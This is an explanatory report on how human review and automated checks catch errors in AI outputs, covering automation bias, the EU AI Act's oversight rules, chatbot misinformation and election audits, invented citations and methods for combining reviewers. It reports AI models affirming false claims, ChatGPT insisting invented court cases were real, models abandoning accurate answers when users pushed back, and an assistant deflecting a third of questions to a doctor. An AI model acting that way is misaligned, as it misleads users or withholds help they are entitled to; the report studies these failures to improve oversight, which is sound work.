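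For bias, Wilson and colleagues studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect two ideas, in this case race and social status. Some employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. When participants took the test before screening résumés, they selected candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes, such as Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often.

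The University of Washington describes this result as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was. The significant results also did not show that people followed the AI less closely. The test may have changed their preferences between candidates without making them better at resisting biased recommendations.

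A more direct response to anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. A teacher could choose a mark or a recruiter could draw up a shortlist, and software could then show where the two answers differ. Wilson and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, because participants chose evenly when they had no recommendation. But they did not judge the same candidates before and after seeing the AI's choices, so the experiment does not show how much of their independent judgement they would keep. The method also takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, so it may be practical only for samples or high-stakes decisions.

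To catch omissions, a reviewer could list the necessary content from the source before reading the draft. For a patient's message, the list might include symptoms that require urgent care, so the reviewer would look for signs of ketoacidosis or a blood clot even if the draft did not mention them. The list has to fit the task, and it cannot cover every possible omission. Even with a complete checklist, people may stay close to a wrong suggestion, as Goulas and colleagues found with teachers.

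A second reader can catch some of what the first one misses. Fifteen of Biro and colleagues' 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis. If a clinic picked two of the 20 at random, the chance that both had missed it would be:

(15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) ≈ 55%

The pair would therefore catch the error about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for one physician. This assumes that the second reader works independently. The benefit will probably be smaller if they see that a colleague has already approved the draft. Adding a second physician also has limited value because the two would still miss a dangerous error more often than not.

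Almost anyone can compare two numbers, but a specialist is more likely to notice that a number breaks an accounting rule. When a rule is simple, software may be more reliable than either. In the teachers' task, for example, software would have given the fair mark by awarding two points for each correct answer, without any judgement.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, though most of these rules do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design such systems so that the people responsible for oversight can, as far as is appropriate:

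- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the organisations that use these systems (deployers) must also provide competent human oversight. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can remove this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases.

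Human oversight is meant to address risks that remain after other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those safeguards. A provider cannot ignore these other requirements and rely on a person to review the outputs of a poor system.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as employment screening, credit scoring and education. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were not ready. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human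 oversight among the postponed duties.

The same amendment weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. Better understanding may help, but in some conditions of Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI's advice even though they considered it poor.

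Article 14 requires that human reviewers be able to override the system, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Reviewers who can override a system may still fail to do so when they should. Biro and colleagues' physicians could edit every draft, and Wilson and colleagues' participants could ignore every recommendation. An organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to measure what reviewers catch, for example by planting known errors among the drafts.

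## What still reaches users in deployed systems

Outsiders can audit a public chatbot by asking it questions and checking the answers. This measures the error rate that remains after every check the provider runs. Outsiders can't plant errors in the chatbot's output and count how many are caught, as an organisation can when its reviewers check its own drafts.

An audit of the answers users receive does not show what each check contributed. Suppose auditors find that 6% of a chatbot's answers are false. The model may have drafted false answers 60% of the time, with a filter correcting nine in ten of them, or only 8% of the time, with a filter correcting a quarter of them.

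Some audits also bypass part of the protection. They send questions through an API, the channel other software uses to reach a model, because this is quicker than typing them into an app. But providers may apply some instructions and filters only in the app, so answers collected through an API may differ from the ones the public sees.

### False stories in the news

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, started testing models in February 2026 on the false claims its reporters were investigating. The reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT through their APIs, just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

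In August Full Fact listed 39 major errors by AI models from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Twenty-seven of the 33 involved pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some entries cover up to four models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. The list doesn't include answers the models got right, so it gives no error rate.

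OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT and the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. This may explain some of the errors. However, a model that cannot access an image should report that, and several models instead described where the image came from.

Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest does not show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

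The articles did help, as every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window gave the correct answer after publication. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran that had been circulating for up to seven months, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. In mid-July, researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

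An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

The AI summaries above search results did worse as a group but still debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was usually right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed, while DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two.

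NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search results, using a more lenient standard. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. The search engines failed more often than the chatbots but less often than the summaries.

The lenient standard helps chatbots because their longer answers often contain a caveat somewhere. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI mention that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misinformed.

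Google and DuckDuckGo objected that many of the failed answers included useful context and links. Google also called the questions rare and unrepresentative. Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, but similar questions may still produce errors.

Chatbots may also compare well with search when people research ordinary political questions. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), people who used chatbots became better informed, to the same extent as people who used internet search.

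### Voting rules and public services

Voters who ask a chatbot about a registration deadline usually haven't heard a false story about it, but the answer may still be wrong. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading election claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026.

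The researchers compared answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers from official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The researchers say that 12% of the answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and inaccurate ones. This may be too low, because their scoring guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away at the polls. Including incomplete answers raises the share to 29%.

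A model can still leave out information after it stops making false statements. According to the news site CyberScoop, another study found no errors from two AI platforms in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But when asked who was running in primaries for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, and a voter could not tell from the list that a candidate was missing.

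Answers also change over time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's new benchmark, covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day. Its staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. As the title suggests, a chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next. So if a provider repeats a reported question and gets a correct answer, that doesn't show the problem is fixed.

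Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The common faults were giving outdated figures and failing to say that a rule applies in only one part of the United Kingdom. One model abandoned a coherent answer.

In January 2024, the UK government published its evaluation of a pilot of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that searched only government web pages and wrote answers from them. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the Government Digital Service observed some hallucinations and concluded that accuracy was not yet high enough for an official site. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted GOV.UK. The pilot used much older models, but its results are still a good reason not to treat user satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

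Templates for such services often include sample answers. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about UK public services and found that including sample answers made the responses shorter and less accurate, with more content that GOV.UK did not support. This benchmark did not test a live service, but it shows that organisations should test their sample answers as carefully as their instructions.

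### Why the reported error rates differ

Two other audits reported much higher failure rates. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged four assistants' answers about the news. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers. The company Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the test's results for elections.

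| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Leading questions about elections, in English | Affirming the false claim | At most 4% for any model |
| NPR | Recent foreign propaganda | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary voter questions, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
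| Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Popular Information | News | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Bloomberg Government | Elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The two failure rates from Forum AI, 36% and 90%, describe the same set of answers. The higher rate also counts bias and choice of sources, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

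The age of a claim also matters. The leading questions about elections concerned recurring claims, such as voting by noncitizens, that fact-checkers have rebutted for years, while Full Fact asked neutral questions before its own rebuttals existed. This difference could offset the extra errors expected from leading questions, since models tend to accept what a user assumes. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

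The 4% figure is also uncertain. Each model answered 50 leading questions in English, so 4% is two answers. A language model scored the answers, and a manual check of a small sample put its accuracy between 92% and 100%. Scoring errors could therefore be as common as the failures.

Most of these audits asked each question in a fresh conversation, but real users may argue with the answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A chatbot that passes a single-question test may therefore still agree with false claims when a user persists.

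Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. This request may help because it can bring in new evidence, while a mistaken objection adds only the user's false claim.

How an audit counts refusals can distort a trend. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero. The chatbots had therefore answered only 69% of the questions in 2024, and 26% of those answers (18 ÷ 69) were false. The rate per answer rose from 26% to 35%, a real deterioration but much less than a doubling. The share of questions answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

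### Invented citations in courts and at conferences

The New York case *Mata v. Avianca* made invented legal citations widely known in 2023. A lawyer for a passenger suing the airline used ChatGPT for research, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A second lawyer then signed the filing without reading the cases.

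Two checks had failed by this point. The first relied on the same model that had invented the cases, and in the second, a lawyer signed the filing without comparing it against a source. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and told the court about two weeks after the filing that they could not find them. In June, more than three months after the filing, the judge fined the lawyers who had cited the cases and their firm $5,000.

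Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it had more than 500 entries by November 2025. It includes only cases where a court addressed the problem, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

Courts have unusually strong after-the-fact review because the opposing side benefits from finding a mistake. Reviewers of scientific papers have less reason to look up every reference. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported on its scan of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1% of those accepted.

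Several reviewers assessed each paper, and the organisers had told them to flag hallucinations. GPTZero published its findings about four months after the conference accepted the papers and more than a month after it took place. An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong, as the organisers pointed out, but it suggests that at least one author did not check the source.

The affected papers had about two invented references each. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented and a reviewer looks up ten at random, the chance of missing both is:

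(40 ÷ 50) × (39 ÷ 49) ≈ 64%

Software can easily look up all 50 references in a database. Someone still has to examine the ones it flags, because a real reference may be missing from the database or contain a small mistake.

### Bias in live use

In the voting audit, all six models served Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. Across the models, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete in English but only 55% in Spanish, a difference of about 144 answers out of 900 in each language. The gap was 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark.

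Most of the 16-point gap came from answers that left out an exception or a necessary step. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. Five of the six models answered through an API, so the gap in their public apps may differ.

The researchers found this gap because they asked the same questions in both languages, which works like a counterfactual pair.

The political content of a model's answers can also vary with the language used. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

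Cases of bias against individuals are harder to find. The lawsuit against Workday over its hiring software is one of the best known, but its claims are still unproven. A rejected applicant can't see the decisions about other applicants. The employer has those decisions but may not record race or disability, and may be reluctant to look for evidence that could help someone sue.

A lawyer can prove that a citation is false by searching a database. The bias cases that become public quickly also tend to be visible in a single output, as with Gemini's historical images and Grok's antisemitic posts. A small but consistent difference in interview rates between groups of job applicants could affect far more people without attracting attention.

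### What incident records leave out

Failures become public, but successful checks usually do not. When a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, no court writes a decision about it. The number of public cases depends on four things:

public cases = outputs × base rate × share of errors that the checks miss × share of missed errors that someone discovers and publishes

The number of public cases can grow even as checking improves. Suppose lawyers use AI ten times as much as before, while their checks improve from catching 50% of false citations to catching 90%. If AI produces false citations at the same rate and the same share of missed ones is discovered, the number of public cases doubles, even though each AI-assisted filing is one-fifth as likely to contain a missed error.

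Readers also can't tell from the list which check works best. It includes only cases in which the checks failed, so human review will appear often simply because many organisations use it. Estimating a catch rate also requires counting the errors that reviewers removed. An organisation can keep such a count for its own work, but few publish one.

The last term in the formula varies most between types of error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that people easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. It is easy to show that a case is invented by looking it up, but showing that the model has subtly misdescribed a real case takes longer because someone has to read the judgment. Court records therefore probably overrepresent invented cases relative to misdescribed ones.

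Omissions may go undetected. The physicians who overlooked a child's diabetic emergency were in a simulation, so the researchers knew what they had missed. In a real clinic, the error might be discovered only if the child became seriously ill and someone went back to the message. The ODI similarly warns that wrong answers about public services could do severe but "likely invisible" harm. For example, a person who never claims a benefit because a chatbot failed to mention it won't know to complain.

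## Comparing the two kinds of check and using them together

An audit of a deployed chatbot measures the combined effect of all its checks. To separate their effects, researchers have to run the same questions through the system with no check, with the built-in check alone, with the review alone, and with both. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) searched six databases for studies up to April 2025 and concluded that few had systematically compared combinations of methods.

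### Experiments that ran both

Hintsanen ran all four versions on the same 50 questions. The built-in check was the instruction to abstain, and the review was the program that blocked inconsistent or unsupported answers. The table shows how often each model hallucinated.

| Model | Neither check | Instruction only | Program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
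| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction prevented more hallucinations than the program in every model, but the program blocked none of the answerable questions. Using both checks did not undo the instruction's needless refusals, because the program can only block answers and can't supply one the model declined to give.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the program alone reduced the number of hallucinations from 25 to 12. When the instruction was also used, the program reduced the number only from 3 to 2. That drop of one could be chance, especially because the model seems to have written new answers for each version of the test. In the TruthfulQA test, GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions with the instruction alone but 2% with both checks, which could not have happened if the program had reviewed the same answers.

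Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, tested a similar sequence on software diagrams. Adding prompt rules against misreading the requirements and against faulty reasoning raised the average F1 by 4.0 percentage points across 13 cases and three models. A later review of the finished diagram code brought no consistent further gain. But that review checked for a different fault, code that departed from the model's own reasoning, so the experiment does not show which kind of check works better on the same errors.

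The hospital system that writes three-sentence patient summaries also combines a restrictive prompt with automatic filters. In a test of 180 summaries, the filters rejected seven, all wrongly, according to *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", which the filter flagged as a reference to race. The other three mentioned the 12-hour period that the risk score covers, but 12 was not on the filter's list of permitted values. No clinician searched the accepted summaries for errors, so it is unknown whether the filters missed any.

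*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the closest comparison on identical texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed the texts in the conversation that produced them, which is a built-in check, and in a new conversation. Models from other developers also reviewed them.

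| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28% | 0.27 |
| Same model, second review in the same conversation | 23% | 0.22 |
| Same model, new conversation | 27% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 0.32 |

GPT-5.4 did best, but its F1 was not significantly higher than that of the same model in a new conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did worse than the writer's own review, so a separate reviewer is not always better than a built-in check. Only a repeated review in the same conversation was significantly worse than a review in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had also reported this result.

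These scores are rough. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and it could credit a finding for having the right line number even if the reviewer had misunderstood the problem. It also counted any real error that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

### The ranges in the healthcare review

Basu and Huynh's review seems to offer a simpler comparison. Its table of results lists a 20–35% reduction in hallucinations for self-reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, and an 85–95% reduction for systems with human involvement. On these figures, a person would be about three times as effective as a built-in check.

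However, the text of the review describes the same ranges differently. There, 20–35% is an improvement in factual accuracy, and 85–95% is the overall accuracy that systems with human involvement achieved. Suppose a system's answers are 80% accurate and a check raises this to 90%. Three percentages describe the result:

- The final accuracy is 90%.
- Accuracy has improved by 12.5% (10 ÷ 80).
- Errors have fallen by 50%, from 20% of answers to 10%.

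A final accuracy of 90% could also result from a check that did nothing, if the system was already 90% accurate.

The review cites no study for the human range. It included ten studies of self-reflection and seven of human involvement, which used different tasks and measures, and Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because the studies differed too much. Human involvement also includes both experts who correct training data and clinicians who approve finished text, but only the clinicians' approval is post-hoc review.

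The two ranges therefore can't be compared, and neither is a reliable estimate for a new system. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, which is far short of an 85% reduction.

### Two checks in a row

Without good direct comparisons, arithmetic can give a rough idea of what to expect from combining the two checks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are false and a prompt instruction halves this to 100. A reviewer who then catches 60% of the false answers leaves 40.

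But the reviewer's 60% catch rate may come from a mix of easy and hard errors. If the prompt has removed mostly easy ones, the reviewer might catch only 30% of the remaining 100 and leave 70. The table assumes that the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of true answers and that staff correct every false answer among the flags.

| Checks | False answers before review | Caught | Left | Total flags | Precision |
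|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 200 | 120 | 80 | 610 | 20% |
| Prompt, then reviewer who catches 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 555 | 11% |
| Prompt, then reviewer who catches 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 525 | 6% |

Because the prompt lowers the base rate, the reviewer's precision falls from about 20% to 11% even if the catch rate stays the same. A manager who looked only at precision might wrongly conclude that the new prompt had made the review worse.

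With b for the base rate, r for the relative reduction from the prompt, and c for the reviewer's catch rate on the errors that the prompt leaves, the general formula is:

residual error rate = b × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Each further check adds another factor of the same form. Its catch rate must be measured on a sample of outputs that have already been through all the earlier checks. The formula also assumes that corrections introduce no new errors, but some corrections in the cardiology pipeline did.

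### Shared blind spots

Adding checks helps little if they all miss the same errors. Suppose that 60 of the 200 false answers contain a misconception that none of the available checks can detect, and that each check independently catches 60% of the other 140. One check leaves 116 false answers, two leave about 82 and three leave about 69. At least 60 will remain no matter how many more of these checks the organisation adds.

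Each of these checks catches 84 of the 200 errors on its own, or 42%. Two checks that each catch 42% but make fully independent mistakes would together miss about 67 errors, slightly fewer than the three checks that share a blind spot miss together.

In Song's results, real reviewers tended to miss the same errors. Claude's first set of reviews, done in new conversations, found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second review by Claude found only eight of the remaining 94. GPT-5.4 found 29 of those 94, or 31%, compared with 43% of all 150. Together, Claude's first reviews and GPT-5.4's found 57% of the planted errors. They would have found about 64% if the two models' mistakes had been independent.

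The mixed pair's better result does not prove that variety was the cause. In the texts where both reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer. Claude's results also varied widely between runs, from 29 to 56 errors, and the mixed pair did worse in some other runs.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that using the same model to write and review is especially risky because it may repeat the reasoning that led to the error. A model from another company can still share a misconception, since developers train on much of the same material. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and others. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the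 same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Checks can also miss the same error because they rely on the same faulty input. In the hospital system, faulty template software labelled every changing measurement as "rising". If a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, was falling, the prompt described it as rising, and the model could repeat this in its summary. The filter compared only numbers, so it could not detect the mistake. A second filter of the same kind would have missed it too, but a check against the original readings could have found it.

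For the same reason, a second reader of a single rejection letter adds little protection against bias, whereas a paired audit can reveal it.

A better plan is to use each check for a different kind of error. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* describes a system whose prompt allows citations only from a supplied database. A program then compares every cited title with the database to find invented references. The program can't detect when the model misrepresents a real paper's findings, so human reviewers check a sample for that.

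### A sensitive check followed by a precise one

If an objection from either of two reviewers is enough to flag an output, they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If the second reviewer checks only what the first has flagged and both must object, false alarms fall, but the second can't catch errors the first missed.

Suppose the first reviewer catches 90% of the 200 false answers and wrongly flags 20% of the 9,800 true ones. It produces 2,140 flags, of which 8% are correct. A second reviewer then confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the mistaken ones. This leaves 358 flags, of which 162, or 45%, are correct. Together, the two reviewers catch 81% of the false answers.

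*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this arrangement to evaluate a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone. One model judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to 312 written cases for safety. It rated 31 answers as dangerous across two candidate models for the phone and three prompts. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, then compared each of these 31 answers with reference answers and standard medical guidance.

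The second judge rated about 21 of the 31 flags as serious errors, about four as false alarms, and the rest as borderline. One serious error was a penicillin dose for syphilis that was about ten times too low. One false alarm was a flag on standard first aid for a choking child. Correcting that flag mattered because it was the only dangerous rating for the model and prompt that Ren chose.

This was a test before release, and the assistant is still a prototype. The second judge did not reread the answers that the first had passed, so the number of dangers the first judge missed is unknown. No clinician has confirmed the verdicts.

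### Past replies as a standard for the reviewer

A reviewer can also improve with better evidence. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a model judge called RAEC for drafted replies to patients at Stanford. It works in four steps:

1. A search program looks for earlier messages to the same physician, department and specialty.
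2. It selects up to five that most resemble the new message, together with the replies that clinicians sent.
3. The judge reads these examples with the draft and decides whether the draft contains an error.
4. If so, the judge classifies the error using a list of 59 types.

The past replies can show things that a medical textbook would not, such as which requests the clinic passes to a nurse. They may also contain a clinician's mistakes, which the judge could treat as normal practice.

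The researchers compared the judge's labels with one physician's on 100 messages. With the past replies, the judge identified 58% of the specific errors the physician had found, up from 29% without the replies. Its precision rose from 23% to 44%. Rewording a judge's instructions often improves one of these measures and worsens the other, so an improvement in both suggests that the past replies added useful information.

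Even so, the judge flagged only 36 of the 100 drafts, whereas the physician found errors in 57. The sample deliberately included many flagged drafts, so 57% is not the usual error rate. But if the clinic had sent only flagged drafts to a person, at least 21 faulty drafts would have passed unread, even if every flag had been correct.

### Sending only risky outputs to people

Organisations often want to have people read only the riskiest outputs. When an automated check makes the selection, the combined catch rate is:

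share of bad outputs sent to a person × share of those that the person catches

If the automated check sends 60% of the bad outputs to a person, who catches a third of those, together they catch only 20%. Reviewers might do better when errors are more common among the texts they see, but too many false alarms could make them do worse. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* cites research in which clinicians overrode between about half and 96% of medication safety alerts. They complied more often when only the most serious alerts interrupted their work.

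An organisation can also choose which outputs to review by how much harm an error could do. A clinic might have a person read every reply that mentions a dose, chest pain or a young child, even if the automated check finds no fault. This rule could still miss a dangerous message that describes the symptoms in unexpected words.

Someone also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, or the organisation won't know what it is missing. This can take a lot of reading. In the example where 40 false answers remain among 9,445 unflagged ones, a sample of 500 would contain only about two.

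### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Planting errors is a quicker way to test reviewers. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney recommends periodically inserting errors into AI outputs, recording whether reviewers find them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The article describes no trial of these recommendations.

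Suppose a manager plants 50 errors over a month and reviewers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 74%. If the reviewers also found 60 real errors that month, the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100, so about 40 probably got through.

This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Invented errors are often easier to find, so reusing real errors that earlier reviewers missed, including omissions, is better. The software must also hold every draft with a planted error until someone has restored the correct text, or the test could send false information to a customer or patient.

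### Turning findings into prompt tests

If a reviewer corrects the same mistake every week, a better prompt might prevent it. Rahmanian and colleagues examined 60 records of a model's reasoning by hand, sorted the errors into 11 types, and then wrote prompt rules against some of those types.

An organisation can follow a similar procedure:

1. Save the input that led to the error, along with a correct answer.
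2. Change the prompt to address the cause.
3. Run the new prompt on the saved case and on similar cases that nobody used in writing it.
4. Rerun older cases, including ones that the model already answered correctly.

The last step matters because a correction can cause the opposite error. Ren found that the model chosen for the midwives' assistant avoided 32.7% of the questions by telling the user to see a doctor. With a new prompt that required specific first steps before any referral, this fell to 3.2%, and the share of key facts included in the answers rose from 14% to 28%. But potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%, or about nine more among the 312 cases.

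The same prompt was more dangerous with another model of similar size. The first judge rated 11 answers dangerous, up from four, and the second judge confirmed about ten of them. An organisation that changes its model should therefore rerun all the tests, even if the prompt stays the same.

Filters need such tests too. After correcting two earlier false alarms in the hospital system, its designer added automatic tests to keep later changes from bringing the false alarms back.

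### The cost of checking

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations and reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing their own replies. The study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not measure how long edits took, and the hospital network was not using AI drafts for live messages. The study used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew its test cases from the remaining 2,000.

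The researchers instead compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. A model judge estimated how much a clinician would have to add or delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. By this estimate, editing the best models' drafts would have taken 25% to 26% less work than writing the whole reply.

Even a reply by another clinician, used as a draft, would have reduced the predicted editing by only 24%. Clinicians often give different acceptable answers to the same message, so many of the predicted edits would reflect personal preference. In practice, a busy clinician might send a reasonable draft that differs from what they would have written. The measure may therefore overestimate the editing, but it also omits the time needed to check sentences that turn out to be correct.

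The drafts also rarely asked about symptoms, which is a serious gap. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, but three small models given no special instructions did so in only 2% of theirs. In one case, a draft suggested dietary changes to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A prompt that listed the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%. It did not reduce the estimated amount of editing these models' drafts needed, so a built-in check may make drafts safer without making them quicker to use.

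Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages when they use AI drafts. He guessed that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially, and said that editing 75% might take longer than starting from scratch. Seegmiller and colleagues cite earlier studies that found minimal time savings.

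Whether review is worth the time also depends on how many errors it removes. Suppose a person needs two minutes to examine each flag in the 10,000-answer example and recognises every real error.

| Checks | Staff time | Errors removed by review | Time per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 20 hours | 120 | 10 minutes |
| Prompt, then reviewer who catches 60% | 18.5 hours | 60 | 18.5 minutes |
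| Prompt, then reviewer who catches 30% | 17.5 hours | 30 | 35 minutes |

Reading all 10,000 answers at the same speed would take 333 hours. If the prompt had already reduced the false answers to 100 and the reader caught a third of those, each correction would take about ten hours of reading. This might be worthwhile for drug doses, where one mistake can kill, but probably not for restaurant recommendations.
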